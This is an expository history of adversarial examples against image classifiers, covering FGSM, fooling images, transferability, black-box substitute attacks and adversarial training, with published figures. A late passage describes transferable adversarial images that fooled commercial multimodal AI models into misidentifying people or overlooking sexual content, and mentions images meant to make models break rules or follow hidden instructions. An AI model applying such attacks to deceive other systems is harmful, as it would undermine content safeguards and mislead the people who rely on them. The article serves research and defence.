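The fast gradient sign method is an untargeted attack. The attacker runs the image through the network, uses backpropagation to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and moves each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its gradient entry. If the linear approximation is good, the loss rises by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries.

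The method uses only the signs of the gradient, even though the sizes show which pixels matter most, because a max-norm limit applies to each pixel separately. Moving an unimportant pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ doesn't reduce how far the important ones can move. Under an L2 limit it would, and the best step would follow the gradient itself. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes this variant, which Kurakin and colleagues called "Fast Gradient L2".

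For logistic regression, no perturbation within the max-norm limit increases the loss more than the one FGSM produces. Its effectiveness on a deep network depends on how closely the linear approximation matches the network's loss within that limit.

### What one step can do

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports these results for FGSM on test images:

| Model | Data | $\varepsilon$ | Error | Average confidence in the wrong answer |
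|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The values of $\varepsilon$ for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are not directly comparable, because MNIST pixels range from 0 to 1, while the CIFAR-10 images were preprocessed to have a standard deviation of about 0.5.

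An $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 is about 64 of the 256 brightness levels, far more than rounding would remove, so the argument about precision does not apply to the MNIST results. The paper instead defends the choice by arguing that MNIST pixels mostly record ink or no ink, so a classifier should handle shades in between, and that people can read the altered digits without difficulty. The change is still large. If no pixel goes past black or white, its L2 norm is $0.25 \times 28 = 7$, more than four times the average that the slower 2013 search needed against a small sigmoid network. FGSM is fast, but it does not search for the nearest adversarial example.

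The picture of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* became the standard illustration of the subject. GoogLeNet, a deep network trained on ImageNet, labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After one FGSM step with $\varepsilon = 0.007$, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The perturbation alone looks like coloured static, and the network labelled it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

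In the panda example, the change of 0.007 is at the limit of precision, since it corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. Goodfellow notes that the attack altered the 32-bit numbers that enter the network, but by too little to change the 8-bit version of the picture used for publication. This fits the theory well, because the network responded strongly to a change that an image file cannot record. It also means an attacker could not have delivered this panda as an ordinary image file.

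One picture is little evidence of how often the attack works on ImageNet. The 2018 survey, citing Kurakin and colleagues, gives an error rate of about 63–69% for $\varepsilon$ from 2 to 32 brightness levels. The rate hardly changed even though the perturbation grew sixteenfold. In a linear model, the shift in the scores would also have grown sixteenfold, and the error would probably have climbed towards 100%. The gradient at the original image seems to become a poor guide as the step gets longer.

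### Testing the rival explanations

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a handwritten 4, added the gradient-sign pattern at many positive and negative strengths $\varepsilon$, and plotted a maxout network's scores for all ten digits. The scores followed long, straight segments. The network gave the right answer only in a short stretch around the original image, and it stayed wrong over wide ranges of $\varepsilon$ on either side. Goodfellow shows a similar plot for a photograph of a car. If adversarial examples lay in small, scattered pockets, the wrong answers should have been brief and scattered among correct ones.

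The linear account predicts this pattern. If the loss is nearly linear, any large enough perturbation that has a positive dot product with the gradient will cause an error, so the errors should fill broad regions. For this reason, Karpathy suggests speaking of "fooling subspaces" instead of fooling images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy also used these broad regions to explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another.

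The plot is good evidence against pockets along that line, but it covers only one direction from one digit, so it does not show how far the region of errors extends in other directions. The scores are also most extreme at large values of $\varepsilon$, where the picture no longer looks like a digit, and the network's behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it behaves near the original.

For a comparison with a less linear model, they turned to radial basis function (RBF) networks. A linear unit responds more and more strongly as the input moves in one direction. An RBF unit responds only near a centre $\mu$:

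$$p(y = 1 \mid x) = \exp\big((x - \mu)^\top \beta \, (x - \mu)\big),$$

where the matrix $\beta$ makes the exponent negative away from the centre, so the probability falls towards zero with distance. FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ made a shallow RBF network misclassify 55.4% of MNIST digits. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%, against 60.6% on clean digits and 97.6% for the fooled maxout network.

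The paper calls RBF networks "naturally immune", meaning that they have low confidence when they are fooled. This immunity is weak, since the network still got more than half of the digits wrong. If $\beta$ is the same for every class, the quadratic terms cancel when two classes are compared, and the decision boundary between them is as flat as a linear classifier's. Comparing the confidences is also a little unfair, because an RBF network can give all ten digits a probability near zero, but a softmax over ten classes always gives its top class at least 10%.

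RBF networks were not a practical replacement because they generalize poorly, recognizing an image only if it is close to a stored centre. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tried to build deeper models with quadratic units, but every version nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error even on its training data. This is their evidence for a conflict between ease of training and robustness, though it may only show that the methods of 2014 could not train such models well.

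Goodfellow lists nearest neighbour, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image, among the methods he and his colleagues had fooled. This need not contradict the linear account, even though nearest neighbour has no weights. To choose between two training images $a$ and $b$ for an input image $x$, the method in effect compares $\|x - a\|^2$ with $\|x - b\|^2$. The $\|x\|^2$ terms cancel, so the difference is a linear function of $x$.

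Another hypothesis was that networks are vulnerable because they learn only to separate classes and never learn what real data looks like. A generative model, which learns the distribution of the data, might then be less vulnerable. The paper tests this with a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that can also classify. It misclassified 0.88% of clean MNIST digits and 97.5% of attacked ones at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. The paper leaves open that some other form of generative training might help.

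The last idea was that each network has its own weaknesses, which should cancel out when several networks are averaged. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and averaged them. An attack on the whole ensemble at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ produced an error rate of 91.1%, compared with 89.4% for a single network. When they aimed the attack at only one of the twelve, the ensemble's error rate was still 87.9%. The networks evidently share most of their weaknesses. Goodfellow also lists weight decay, training with noise and averaging over several glimpses of an image among the remedies that failed.

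### Fooling images

In the same month, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) presented "fooling images", which look like static or abstract patterns to a person but which a network labels as familiar objects with near certainty. These are not adversarial examples in the sense of slightly altered inputs, because there is no original picture that the network labelled correctly.

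Their main method was an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites, which needs only the network's confidences and no gradients. It keeps the best image found so far for each class. At each step it picks one of these images at random, mutates it and shows the result to the network. If the new image gets a higher confidence for some class than the current best, it takes that place, whichever class its parent came from. Nguyen and colleagues ran the algorithm with two ways of describing an image:

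- In the direct encoding, every pixel has its own numbers, which start as random noise and mutate independently. The results look like television static.
- In the indirect encoding, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its position. It uses functions such as sines and Gaussians, which produce repetition and symmetry. The full name is compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN.

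On MNIST, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. On ImageNet, the direct encoding reached a median of only 21.59% against AlexNet after 20,000 generations, although it passed 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. The CPPN encoding reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs that it labelled correctly was 86.7%, so a confidence threshold would not have separated the CPPN images from real photographs.

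Many of the CPPN images contain features of the class the network assigned to them. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, the "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to evolve recognizable pictures, but they concluded that the evolutionary algorithm needs to produce only the features that distinguish one class from the others. When they deleted some copies of a repeated element, the network's confidence often fell slightly, which suggests that it was adding up local evidence and relied little on the overall shape.

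Nguyen and colleagues also tried to prevent fooling by adding fooling images to the training data as an extra class. This did not work on MNIST. After fifteen rounds, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set, and the algorithm still found new ones with a median confidence of 99.15%. On ImageNet, one round lowered the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. They suspected that CPPN patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. The retrained network seemed to have learned the general style of these patterns, since it put 45 of 70 recognizable CPPN pictures from another project into the fooling class.

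Their leading explanation was that such networks are discriminative, meaning they learn to divide the input space among the classes. The region assigned to a class can be far larger than the area its training images occupy. The network gives high confidence to an image deep inside that region, even if the image is nowhere near a real example. The researchers cited the linear account as support for this view.

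### The reply: random noise is enough

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy answered in an appendix that evolution was mostly unnecessary. If scores are roughly linear, they keep growing as the input moves away from the data, so almost any distant point should get a confident label. They fed random noise to several models, drawing each value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and counted an error whenever a model gave any class a probability above 50%.

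| Model | Data | Error on noise | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network, softmax output | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network, separate output for each class | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression (linear) | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | none |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The labels were very uneven. The MNIST maxout network put 45.3% of its mistakes in the class "5" and none in "8", and the CIFAR-10 network classified about half of its mistakes as frogs and none as airplanes. Nguyen and colleagues had solved the harder problem of producing an image for every class. The method in the appendix targets a chosen class by adding a single gradient step towards it. On CIFAR-10, one step succeeded 75.3% of the time on average, with rates from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks, and an attacker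 can draw new noise until the step succeeds.

The noise makes the test easier for the attacker, because about half of its values are negative, which no MNIST pixel can be, and it is typically as far from a black image as an entirely white image is. The appendix has no ImageNet experiment and acknowledges that evolution may be needed there.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) later supported the general claim with a proof. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* shows that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes a network of rectified linear units as confident as one likes. Such a network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so an input that moves outwards along a straight line eventually enters a piece that it never leaves. From there on, the gap between the top two scores grows in proportion to the distance, and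 the softmax confidence approaches 100%. The only condition is that no two classes have identical weights in that piece. Hein and colleagues also proved that the confidence of RBF networks, by contrast, spreads evenly over the classes far from the data.

They also note that the first theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded and so an image cannot move outwards forever. The theorem therefore supports the reply about noise but does not explain fooling images that stay within the normal range of brightness.

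Such images are still easy to make. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the 2014 attacks on AlexNet and on two later networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. With about six times as many queries per class, the direct encoding that had done poorly against AlexNet reached a median confidence of 99.91%. The 2014 result was poor mostly because the search stopped too soon, so Goodfellow and his co-authors were right that patterned images are not essential, even on ImageNet.

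Gupta and colleagues then tried a simpler method. They started from a black image, changed one colour value of one random pixel at a time, and kept each change that raised the confidence in the target class. After 50,000 tries per class, the median confidence was 96.85% for AlexNet, 98.02% for ResNet-50 and 99.61% for the transformer, with less than 4% of the pixels altered in each case. The transformer was the easiest to fool, which is hard to explain with an account based on piecewise linear units, because a transformer also multiplies quantities that it computes from the input, and so is not piecewise linear.

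Retraining did not help much either. Gupta and colleagues retrained the networks with an extra class for fooling images, but the new attack reached at least 97% on all three networks when allowed three times as many queries. The old CPPN attack reached 83.97% on the retrained AlexNet, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had seen it fall to 11.7%. The retraining method may explain the difference, since Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned an existing network and Nguyen and colleagues trained a new one.

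### How linear are the networks?

The 2014 experiments show that one gradient step is enough to fool a range of models, and the algebra shows that a linear model with many inputs can be vulnerable. Neither result establishes the paper's larger claim that linearity is the primary cause of adversarial examples in deep networks. FGSM can also succeed on a curved loss, as long as the loss is higher at the end of the step than at the start.

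Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linearity assumption directly. Their algorithm takes the straight line between two inputs and computes every point at which a piecewise linear network passes from one linear piece to the next. They applied it to the line from a test image to its FGSM version, using networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The line crossed many pieces, typically more than a line of the same length in a random direction. If the linear account were literally true, it would have stayed within one piece.

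The linear explanation could still hold if neighbouring pieces had almost the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image, the only one FGSM uses, with the gradient in each piece along the way. The average error was more than 250%. They conclude that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. At least for the networks they tested, the loss gradient at an image describes the network badly even a short distance away.

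Iterative attacks, which take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one, are considerably stronger than FGSM. This is further evidence against the linear explanation, because if the loss were linear within the permitted range, FGSM would already raise it as far as possible and recomputing the gradient would gain nothing. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) calls the linear theory foundational but counts the strength of iterative attacks among the facts the theory struggles to explain.

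Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attack are more linear than ordinary ones, with up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that ordinary networks are vulnerable because they are "too linear", partly because that phrase conflates straightness with steepness. The rise in loss that FGSM predicts is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute slopes, so a perfectly linear function would be robust if its slopes were very small, but not if it had moderate slopes in 150,000 directions. The $\varepsilon m n$ calculation describes the combined effect of many modest slopes, and the finding that the slopes change along the way does not invalidate it. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether having fewer pieces makes a network robust, whether robustness leads to fewer pieces, or whether something else produces both.

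## 2013 to 2016: why an example made for one model fools another

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy also wanted the linear explanation to account for transfer, which neither the pocket hypothesis nor the Lipschitz bounds could explain. In early measurements, adversarial examples often transferred between models, but how often depended heavily on the size of the perturbation and the output the attacker wanted.

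### The 2013 measurements

Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits in half and trained three small sigmoid networks. Two were trained on the first half, one with hidden layers of 100 and 100 units and the other with layers of 123 and 456. The third was trained on the second half and had layers of 100 and 100 units. For each network, the researchers altered the test digits just enough to make it misread all of them, then tested the other two networks on the altered digits. They repeated the test with the distortion increased from about 0.06 to 0.1.

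| Examples made for | Tested on | Error, smallest changes | Error, enlarged changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–100, first half | 123–456, first half | 26.2% | 98% |
| 123–456, first half | 100–100, first half | 6.25% | 96% |
| 100–100, first half | 100–100, second half | 5.9% | 43% |
| 123–456, first half | 100–100, second half | 5.1% | 22% |
| 100–100, second half | 100–100, first half | 8.2% | 27% |
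| 100–100, second half | 123–456, first half | 8.2% | 50% |
| Gaussian noise of equal size | all three | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

The networks misread about 2% of the unaltered digits, so the smallest changes added only three to six percentage points to the error of a network trained on different digits. The claim that different models misclassify the same examples is too strong for examples made with the smallest changes.

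The enlarged changes are better evidence, because the search for the smallest change stops just past the first network's decision boundary. The resulting example does not fool a network whose boundary is slightly further away, even if both networks are weak in the same direction. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues later measured these distances for two MNIST networks in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). In the adversarial direction, the first network's boundary was an average L2 distance of 1.64 from a digit, and the two boundaries were only 0.32 apart. A perturbation about a fifth longer than the minimum would typically cross both.

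Noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the networks must be vulnerable to changes in some of the same directions. Networks trained on different digit images share fewer of these directions, since the enlarged examples then succeeded only 22–50% of the time. These results come from small networks without convolutional layers, trained on MNIST.

### Do networks resemble a linear classifier?

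Broad regions of error could explain why an adversarial example fools more than one model, but not why the models often give it the same wrong label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposes that neural networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. Such a classifier learns roughly the same weights from different samples of the data, because learning algorithms generalize. Networks that resemble it would therefore be vulnerable to perturbations in the same directions and make the same mistakes.

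To test this, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave two shallow models adversarial examples that had fooled a deep maxout network. Softmax regression, which is linear, chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 54.6% of the time. An RBF network, which is less linear, did so 16.0% of the time. Much of this difference arose because the RBF network made fewer mistakes. On only the examples that each shallow model also got wrong, softmax regression agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Dividing each model's first percentage by its second shows that about 65% of the examples also fooled softmax regression and about 29% also fooled the RBF network.

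Two models choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would agree 11% of the time, far less than 84.6%. Some agreement beyond chance is expected, though, because some digits look alike, and any reasonable classifier might mistake an altered 4 for a 9. The RBF network agreed with softmax regression 53.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as it agreed with the maxout network. Goodfellow and his colleagues conclude that the RBF network must have a strong linear component. One could equally conclude that the data lead all models, linear or not, to confuse the same digits. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations because it includes neither a second maxout network for comparison nor a figure for agreement on ordinary mistakes. It does show that the models share many mistakes, and that softmax regression, the linear model, shares more of the maxout network's mistakes than the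 RBF network does. Goodfellow and his colleagues say that their hypothesis does not explain every mistake that transfers.

The 2013 paper tests this more directly by trying examples made for linear classifiers on neural networks. Examples made for its least regularized linear classifier, with a distortion of 0.062, fooled two sigmoid networks only 2% and 3.9% of the time. Examples made for the most heavily regularized one had a larger distortion, 0.14, and fooled the same networks 48.1% and 47% of the time. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 fooled them no more than 5% of the time. Linear classifiers can therefore help find directions in which networks are weak, but about half of the examples made for the most heavily regularized one still failed.

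### Substitute models

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) used transfer to attack networks without access to their parameters or training data. The attacker sees only the label that the target gives to each image. The attacker trains a substitute on those labels, makes adversarial examples for the substitute, and then uses them against the target, as Biggio's group had done with malware detectors in 2013. The paper added a way to start from very few images, using the substitute's gradients to choose what to query next.

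The first target was a network trained by MetaMind, an online service that built classifiers automatically. The researchers uploaded MNIST and received a network that was 94.97% accurate, but they could not see its design. From 150 test digits they trained a substitute with an accuracy of 81.20%. FGSM examples made for the substitute, with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, fooled MetaMind's network 84.24% of the time. To test whether the attack depended on having real MNIST digits, they repeated it with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad. The new substitute was 67.00% accurate, but its examples still fooled MetaMind's network 78.72% of the time.

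So the substitute need not be a good copy. In a second experiment, on 43 kinds of German traffic sign, the least accurate of three substitutes did about as well as the others or better. Perturbation size mattered much more. Against an MNIST network that the researchers trained themselves, the success rate was 22.35% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and 85.22% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. A change of 0.5 can turn both black and white pixels mid-grey, which could erase a digit, and the researchers advise against going above 0.4.

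Papernot and colleagues also looked for the cause in the gradients. FGSM would produce the same perturbation for two networks whose gradient signs agreed at every pixel. A statistical test on 10,000 digits showed that the signs of the target and the substitutes were not independent. The signs agreed most often near the centre of the image, where the strokes are. However, the strength of the correlation did not predict transfer, since the substitute with the most transferable examples had the lowest correlation score.

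Three months later, in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) compared five kinds of classifier on MNIST: a neural network, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, nearest neighbour and a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single pixels. They first trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Examples made for one logistic regression model fooled the others more than 94% of the time. This supports the premise of the 2014 hypothesis that linear classifiers learn similar weights from different samples. For neural networks the rate was at least 49%, and the other three kinds were more resistant.

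Transfer rates between different kinds of model varied widely. Examples made for logistic regression fooled the support vector machine 91.43% of the time and the decision tree 87.42%. The neural network was the hardest to fool, with error rates from 0.82% to 38.27% depending on the source of the examples. Logistic regression's examples should have fooled the network more often if it closely resembled a linear classifier, although it may simply have needed a larger perturbation than the $\varepsilon = 0.25$ in this test. Examples made for the decision tree are hard to compare with the rest because they changed the image only about a tenth as much. Letting all five models vote did not prevent transfer, since logistic regression's examples still fooled the vote 44.14% of the time.

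The same paper reports attacks on models that Amazon and Google had trained for the researchers on MNIST. After 800 queries, examples from a logistic regression substitute fooled Amazon's model 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%, at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. These rates are weak evidence about deep networks, because Amazon's model was also a logistic regression, according to its documentation, and Google's may also have been linear. Google did not disclose its method, but its model's accuracy of 92% is about what the least regularized linear classifier achieved in the 2013 experiments.

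### Untargeted and targeted attacks on ImageNet

In all these attacks on services, the researchers had supplied the training data themselves, and the images were small. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) instead used ImageNet and five public networks: three versions of ResNet, with 50, 101 and 152 layers, plus VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They chose 100 photographs that all five networks labelled correctly. For targeted attacks, they gave each photograph a wrong target label whose meaning was far from that of the true one.

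The table gives the range of success rates on networks that were not used to make the examples. Distortion here is on a scale from 0 to 255, not 0 to 1.

| Perturbation | Distortion | Success on the other network |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, any wrong label | 23.6 | 14–33% |
| Untargeted, made for one network, very small | 1.2–1.6 | 0–16% |
| Untargeted, made for one network | 22.5–23.8 | 61–95% |
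| Untargeted, made for four networks | 17.2–17.8 | 94–100% |
| Targeted, made for one network | 22.9–23.6 | 0–4% |
| Targeted, made for four networks | 29.7–31.1 | 11–46% |

The ostrich pictures of 2013 had an average distortion of about 1.7 on this scale. Changes of roughly that size barely transferred, so the experiments do not support combining the two best-known claims about adversarial examples, that the changes are invisible and that they fool other models. At a distortion of 23, most untargeted examples transferred, but plain noise of that size also changed up to a third of the labels.

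Targeted examples still worked almost perfectly on the network they were made for, but other networks rarely gave them the chosen label. To investigate, Liu and colleagues plotted the labels each network gave on a plane through the input space around one photograph. The region with the correct label had a similar boundary in all five networks, but beyond it the networks gave different wrong labels. An untargeted attack only has to cross this boundary, while a targeted attack also has to reach the region with the chosen label. Each network's plane contained at most 21 of the 1,000 labels, which helps explain why a single gradient step rarely reaches a chosen one.

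Liu and colleagues got targeted attacks to transfer by making each example for four networks at once. They reasoned that a perturbation that fools several models is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. The success rate on a fifth network was 38–46% when that network was a ResNet, but 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet. When the fifth network was a ResNet, the other four always included two ResNets, so their similarity probably accounts for part of the higher rates.

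They also sent examples to Clarifai, a commercial service with its own set of labels, whose model and training data were unknown. Of the targeted examples made for four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the original picture, and 18% received labels close to the target. For examples made for VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. A picture of a dog sled, altered to be classified as "rose hip", was labeled "cherry", "branch" and "fruit". The researchers judged by eye which labels were close enough to the target.

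### How much do the models share?

The ImageNet results contradict a central part of the 2014 explanation. If all networks resembled one linear classifier, their loss gradients should point in similar directions. Liu and colleagues found average cosines of only 0.01 to 0.04 between the gradients of different networks, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. To a first approximation, a step along one network's gradient raises a second network's loss only 1–4% as much as an equally long step along the second network's own gradient. These cosines are still larger than chance would produce, since two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.003.

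As one photograph was moved along VGG-16's gradient, ResNet-152's label went from right to wrong and back more than once before it stayed wrong. In the slice, VGG-16 also had a small region of wrong answers close to the photograph that the other networks lacked, so an example there would fool only VGG-16. This is only one image, but it looks more like the pockets proposed in 2013 than the broad regions of the linear account.

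Yet the networks tended to make the same mistakes. When an example made for VGG-16 fooled two networks, they gave the same wrong label in 12–40% of cases, out of 999 possible wrong labels. Some labels were common, such as "jigsaw puzzle", which made up 7–15% of each network's answers. But if the networks' answers had been independent, both would have answered "jigsaw puzzle" only 1–2% of the time, so common labels alone do not explain the overlap.

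Tramèr and colleagues measured the overlap by counting the perpendicular directions in which an image is vulnerable. Suppose that a perturbation must raise the loss by at least a fraction $\alpha$ of what a step straight along the gradient would achieve. Under the linear approximation, its cosine with the gradient must be at least $\alpha$. The squares of the cosines between the gradient and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so $k$ such directions must satisfy

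$$k\alpha^2 \le 1, \quad \text{or} \quad k \le \frac{1}{\alpha^2}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, there can be at most 25 such directions. On MNIST, with perturbations of length 5, an average of 44 directions fooled one fully connected network, and 25 of these also fooled a second. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the second network 89% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets. For two convolutional networks, the averages were only 15 directions for the first network and 2 shared with the second, so the often-quoted figure of 25 shared dimensions does not apply to networks in general.

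They also proved that, under certain conditions on the data, shifting an image along the difference between the averages of two classes fools both linear models and some more complex ones. This direction depends on the data, so models can be vulnerable to it without resembling a linear classifier. They then showed that transfer is not inevitable by building a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples failed to transfer between linear and quadratic models, although both kinds were accurate and easy to fool directly.

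### Transfer between recent models

The share of adversarial examples that transfer still varies widely, from a few percent to almost 100% according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026), a study of classifiers that read ballots, reports a rate of 0.6% for one pair of models.

Similarity between the models explains some of the variation. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that examples transfer well between closely related models, such as small and large versions of the same architecture, but less well between unrelated ones. Examples made for adversarially trained models transferred more widely. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), a shared underlying network mattered for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered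 for another. The same study warns that a low transfer rate is poor evidence that the target is robust, because the attacker may just have chosen an unsuitable source model.

Commercial models that answer questions about images are vulnerable too. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) deliberately used an old method. They made each example to fool several public models at once, as Liu's group had done in 2016, using versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. The examples transferred to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make models mistake one person for another or overlook sexual content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

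Newer methods have made targeted attacks more reliable. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average targeted success rate of 66.7% on three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, compared with 45.2% for the best earlier method in its tests. These rates are not directly comparable with the 2016 figures, because the newer models answer in free text instead of choosing from 1,000 labels.

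Transfer still depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. According to Zhang and colleagues, images that make a model misidentify what they show transfer consistently, but images meant to make it break its rules or follow hidden instructions transfer unreliably. They attribute the difference to low-level visual features that many models share.

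## 2013 to 2017: training networks against adversarial examples

Each explanation of adversarial examples suggests a remedy. If adversarial examples lie in small pockets that the training data missed, adding them to the training data should cover those pockets. If they arise because the network responds almost linearly to thousands of inputs, training should make it less sensitive to changes in the directions an attacker would choose. Researchers tried both remedies between 2013 and 2017, and most of the early defences failed in ways that are relevant to the explanations.

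Szegedy and colleagues were the first to try training a network on adversarial examples, in 2013. They mixed a pool of these examples into the MNIST training set and continually replaced a random part of the pool with new examples made for the current network. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units reached a test error below 1.2%. Networks of that size got 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The method brought an improvement only when the researchers altered the outputs of each layer as well as the images, kept a separate pool for each layer, and trained the layers above on that pool.

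These figures are for ordinary digits. The paper doesn't report how much distortion it took to fool the retrained network, so the experiment showed that adversarial examples are useful training data but did not show that they make a network robust. The L-BFGS search was also too slow for larger experiments.

### The worst case for a linear model

FGSM, the one-step gradient attack of 2014, was fast enough to generate new adversarial examples at every training step. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* first analyzes how training on such examples affects logistic regression, where the worst perturbation has an exact formula.

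Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1. The margin $y(w \cdot x + b)$ is positive when the model is right, and it grows with the model's confidence. The loss is

$$\zeta\big(-y(w \cdot x + b)\big), \quad \text{where} \quad \zeta(z) = \log(1 + e^z).$$

As before, the worst perturbation with a max norm of $\varepsilon$ follows the signs of the weights. Here it shrinks the margin by $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$, the L1 norm, is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Worst-case training therefore minimizes the average of

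$$\zeta\big(\varepsilon \|w\|_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)\big).$$

(The paper prints $y$ in front of the whole bracket, which would make the perturbation help the model on one of the two classes.)

L1 weight decay penalizes the same quantity, but it adds the penalty to the loss, outside $\zeta$. If $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$ is 4, an image with a margin of 10 has a worst-case loss of only about 0.002, while the attack raises the loss on an image with a margin of 1 from 0.3 to 3.0. Worst-case training therefore stops shrinking the weights once the margins are large enough that the attack barely raises the loss, whereas weight decay continues to shrink them.

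With more than two classes, weight decay overestimates the attacker's power even more, because one perturbation usually cannot align with the weights of every class at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained maxout networks successfully on adversarial examples with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, but an L1 penalty with a coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left more than 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients did not hurt training, but they brought no benefit.

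A network with a large enough hidden layer can keep its score constant around each training image and still give different images different scores, which a linear model cannot do. The three researchers therefore expected adversarial training to help deep networks much more than linear models.

### Training on one-step attacks

They trained maxout networks on a loss that gave equal weight to each clean digit and its FGSM version. The error on clean MNIST digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. They then enlarged each layer from 240 to 1,600 units. The larger network overfitted without adversarial training, with an error of 1.14%, but averaged 0.782% over five runs with it. This was about the same as the best earlier result, 0.79%, for models that don't use the layout of the pixels.

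The network also became harder to fool. As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of network on random noise with the same max norm:

| Training data | Error on FGSM examples, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Digits with $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random in each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Digits with uniform noise between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ | 90.4% | 97.8% |
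| Clean digits and FGSM examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Random noise did almost nothing because the effects of random changes mostly cancel, and about half the time the noise lowers the loss. Both the linear account and the pocket hypothesis predict this, since random noise would rarely land in a pocket. Training on FGSM examples protected test digits the network had never seen. This is better evidence against the pocket hypothesis, because it would be surprising if every image had its own scattered pockets.

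FGSM examples made for the original network fooled the retrained one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples made with the retrained network's own gradient (17.9%). This looked odd because knowing a network's parameters should make an attack stronger.

### Label leaking and gradient masking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied adversarial training to ImageNet, using the deep network Inception v3. After training on FGSM examples, the network correctly labelled 76.6% of clean photographs and 87.0% of photographs that FGSM had altered by 16 brightness levels, so the attack made the photographs easier for it to classify.

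They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, and its single step leaves a pattern regular enough that a network can learn to infer the label from it. A label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made using the true label but misclassifies the one made without it. The effect vanished when the researchers instead took one step towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, which doesn't require the true label. They also re-examined the adversarially trained MNIST network of 2014 and found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits, too few to account for its improvement.

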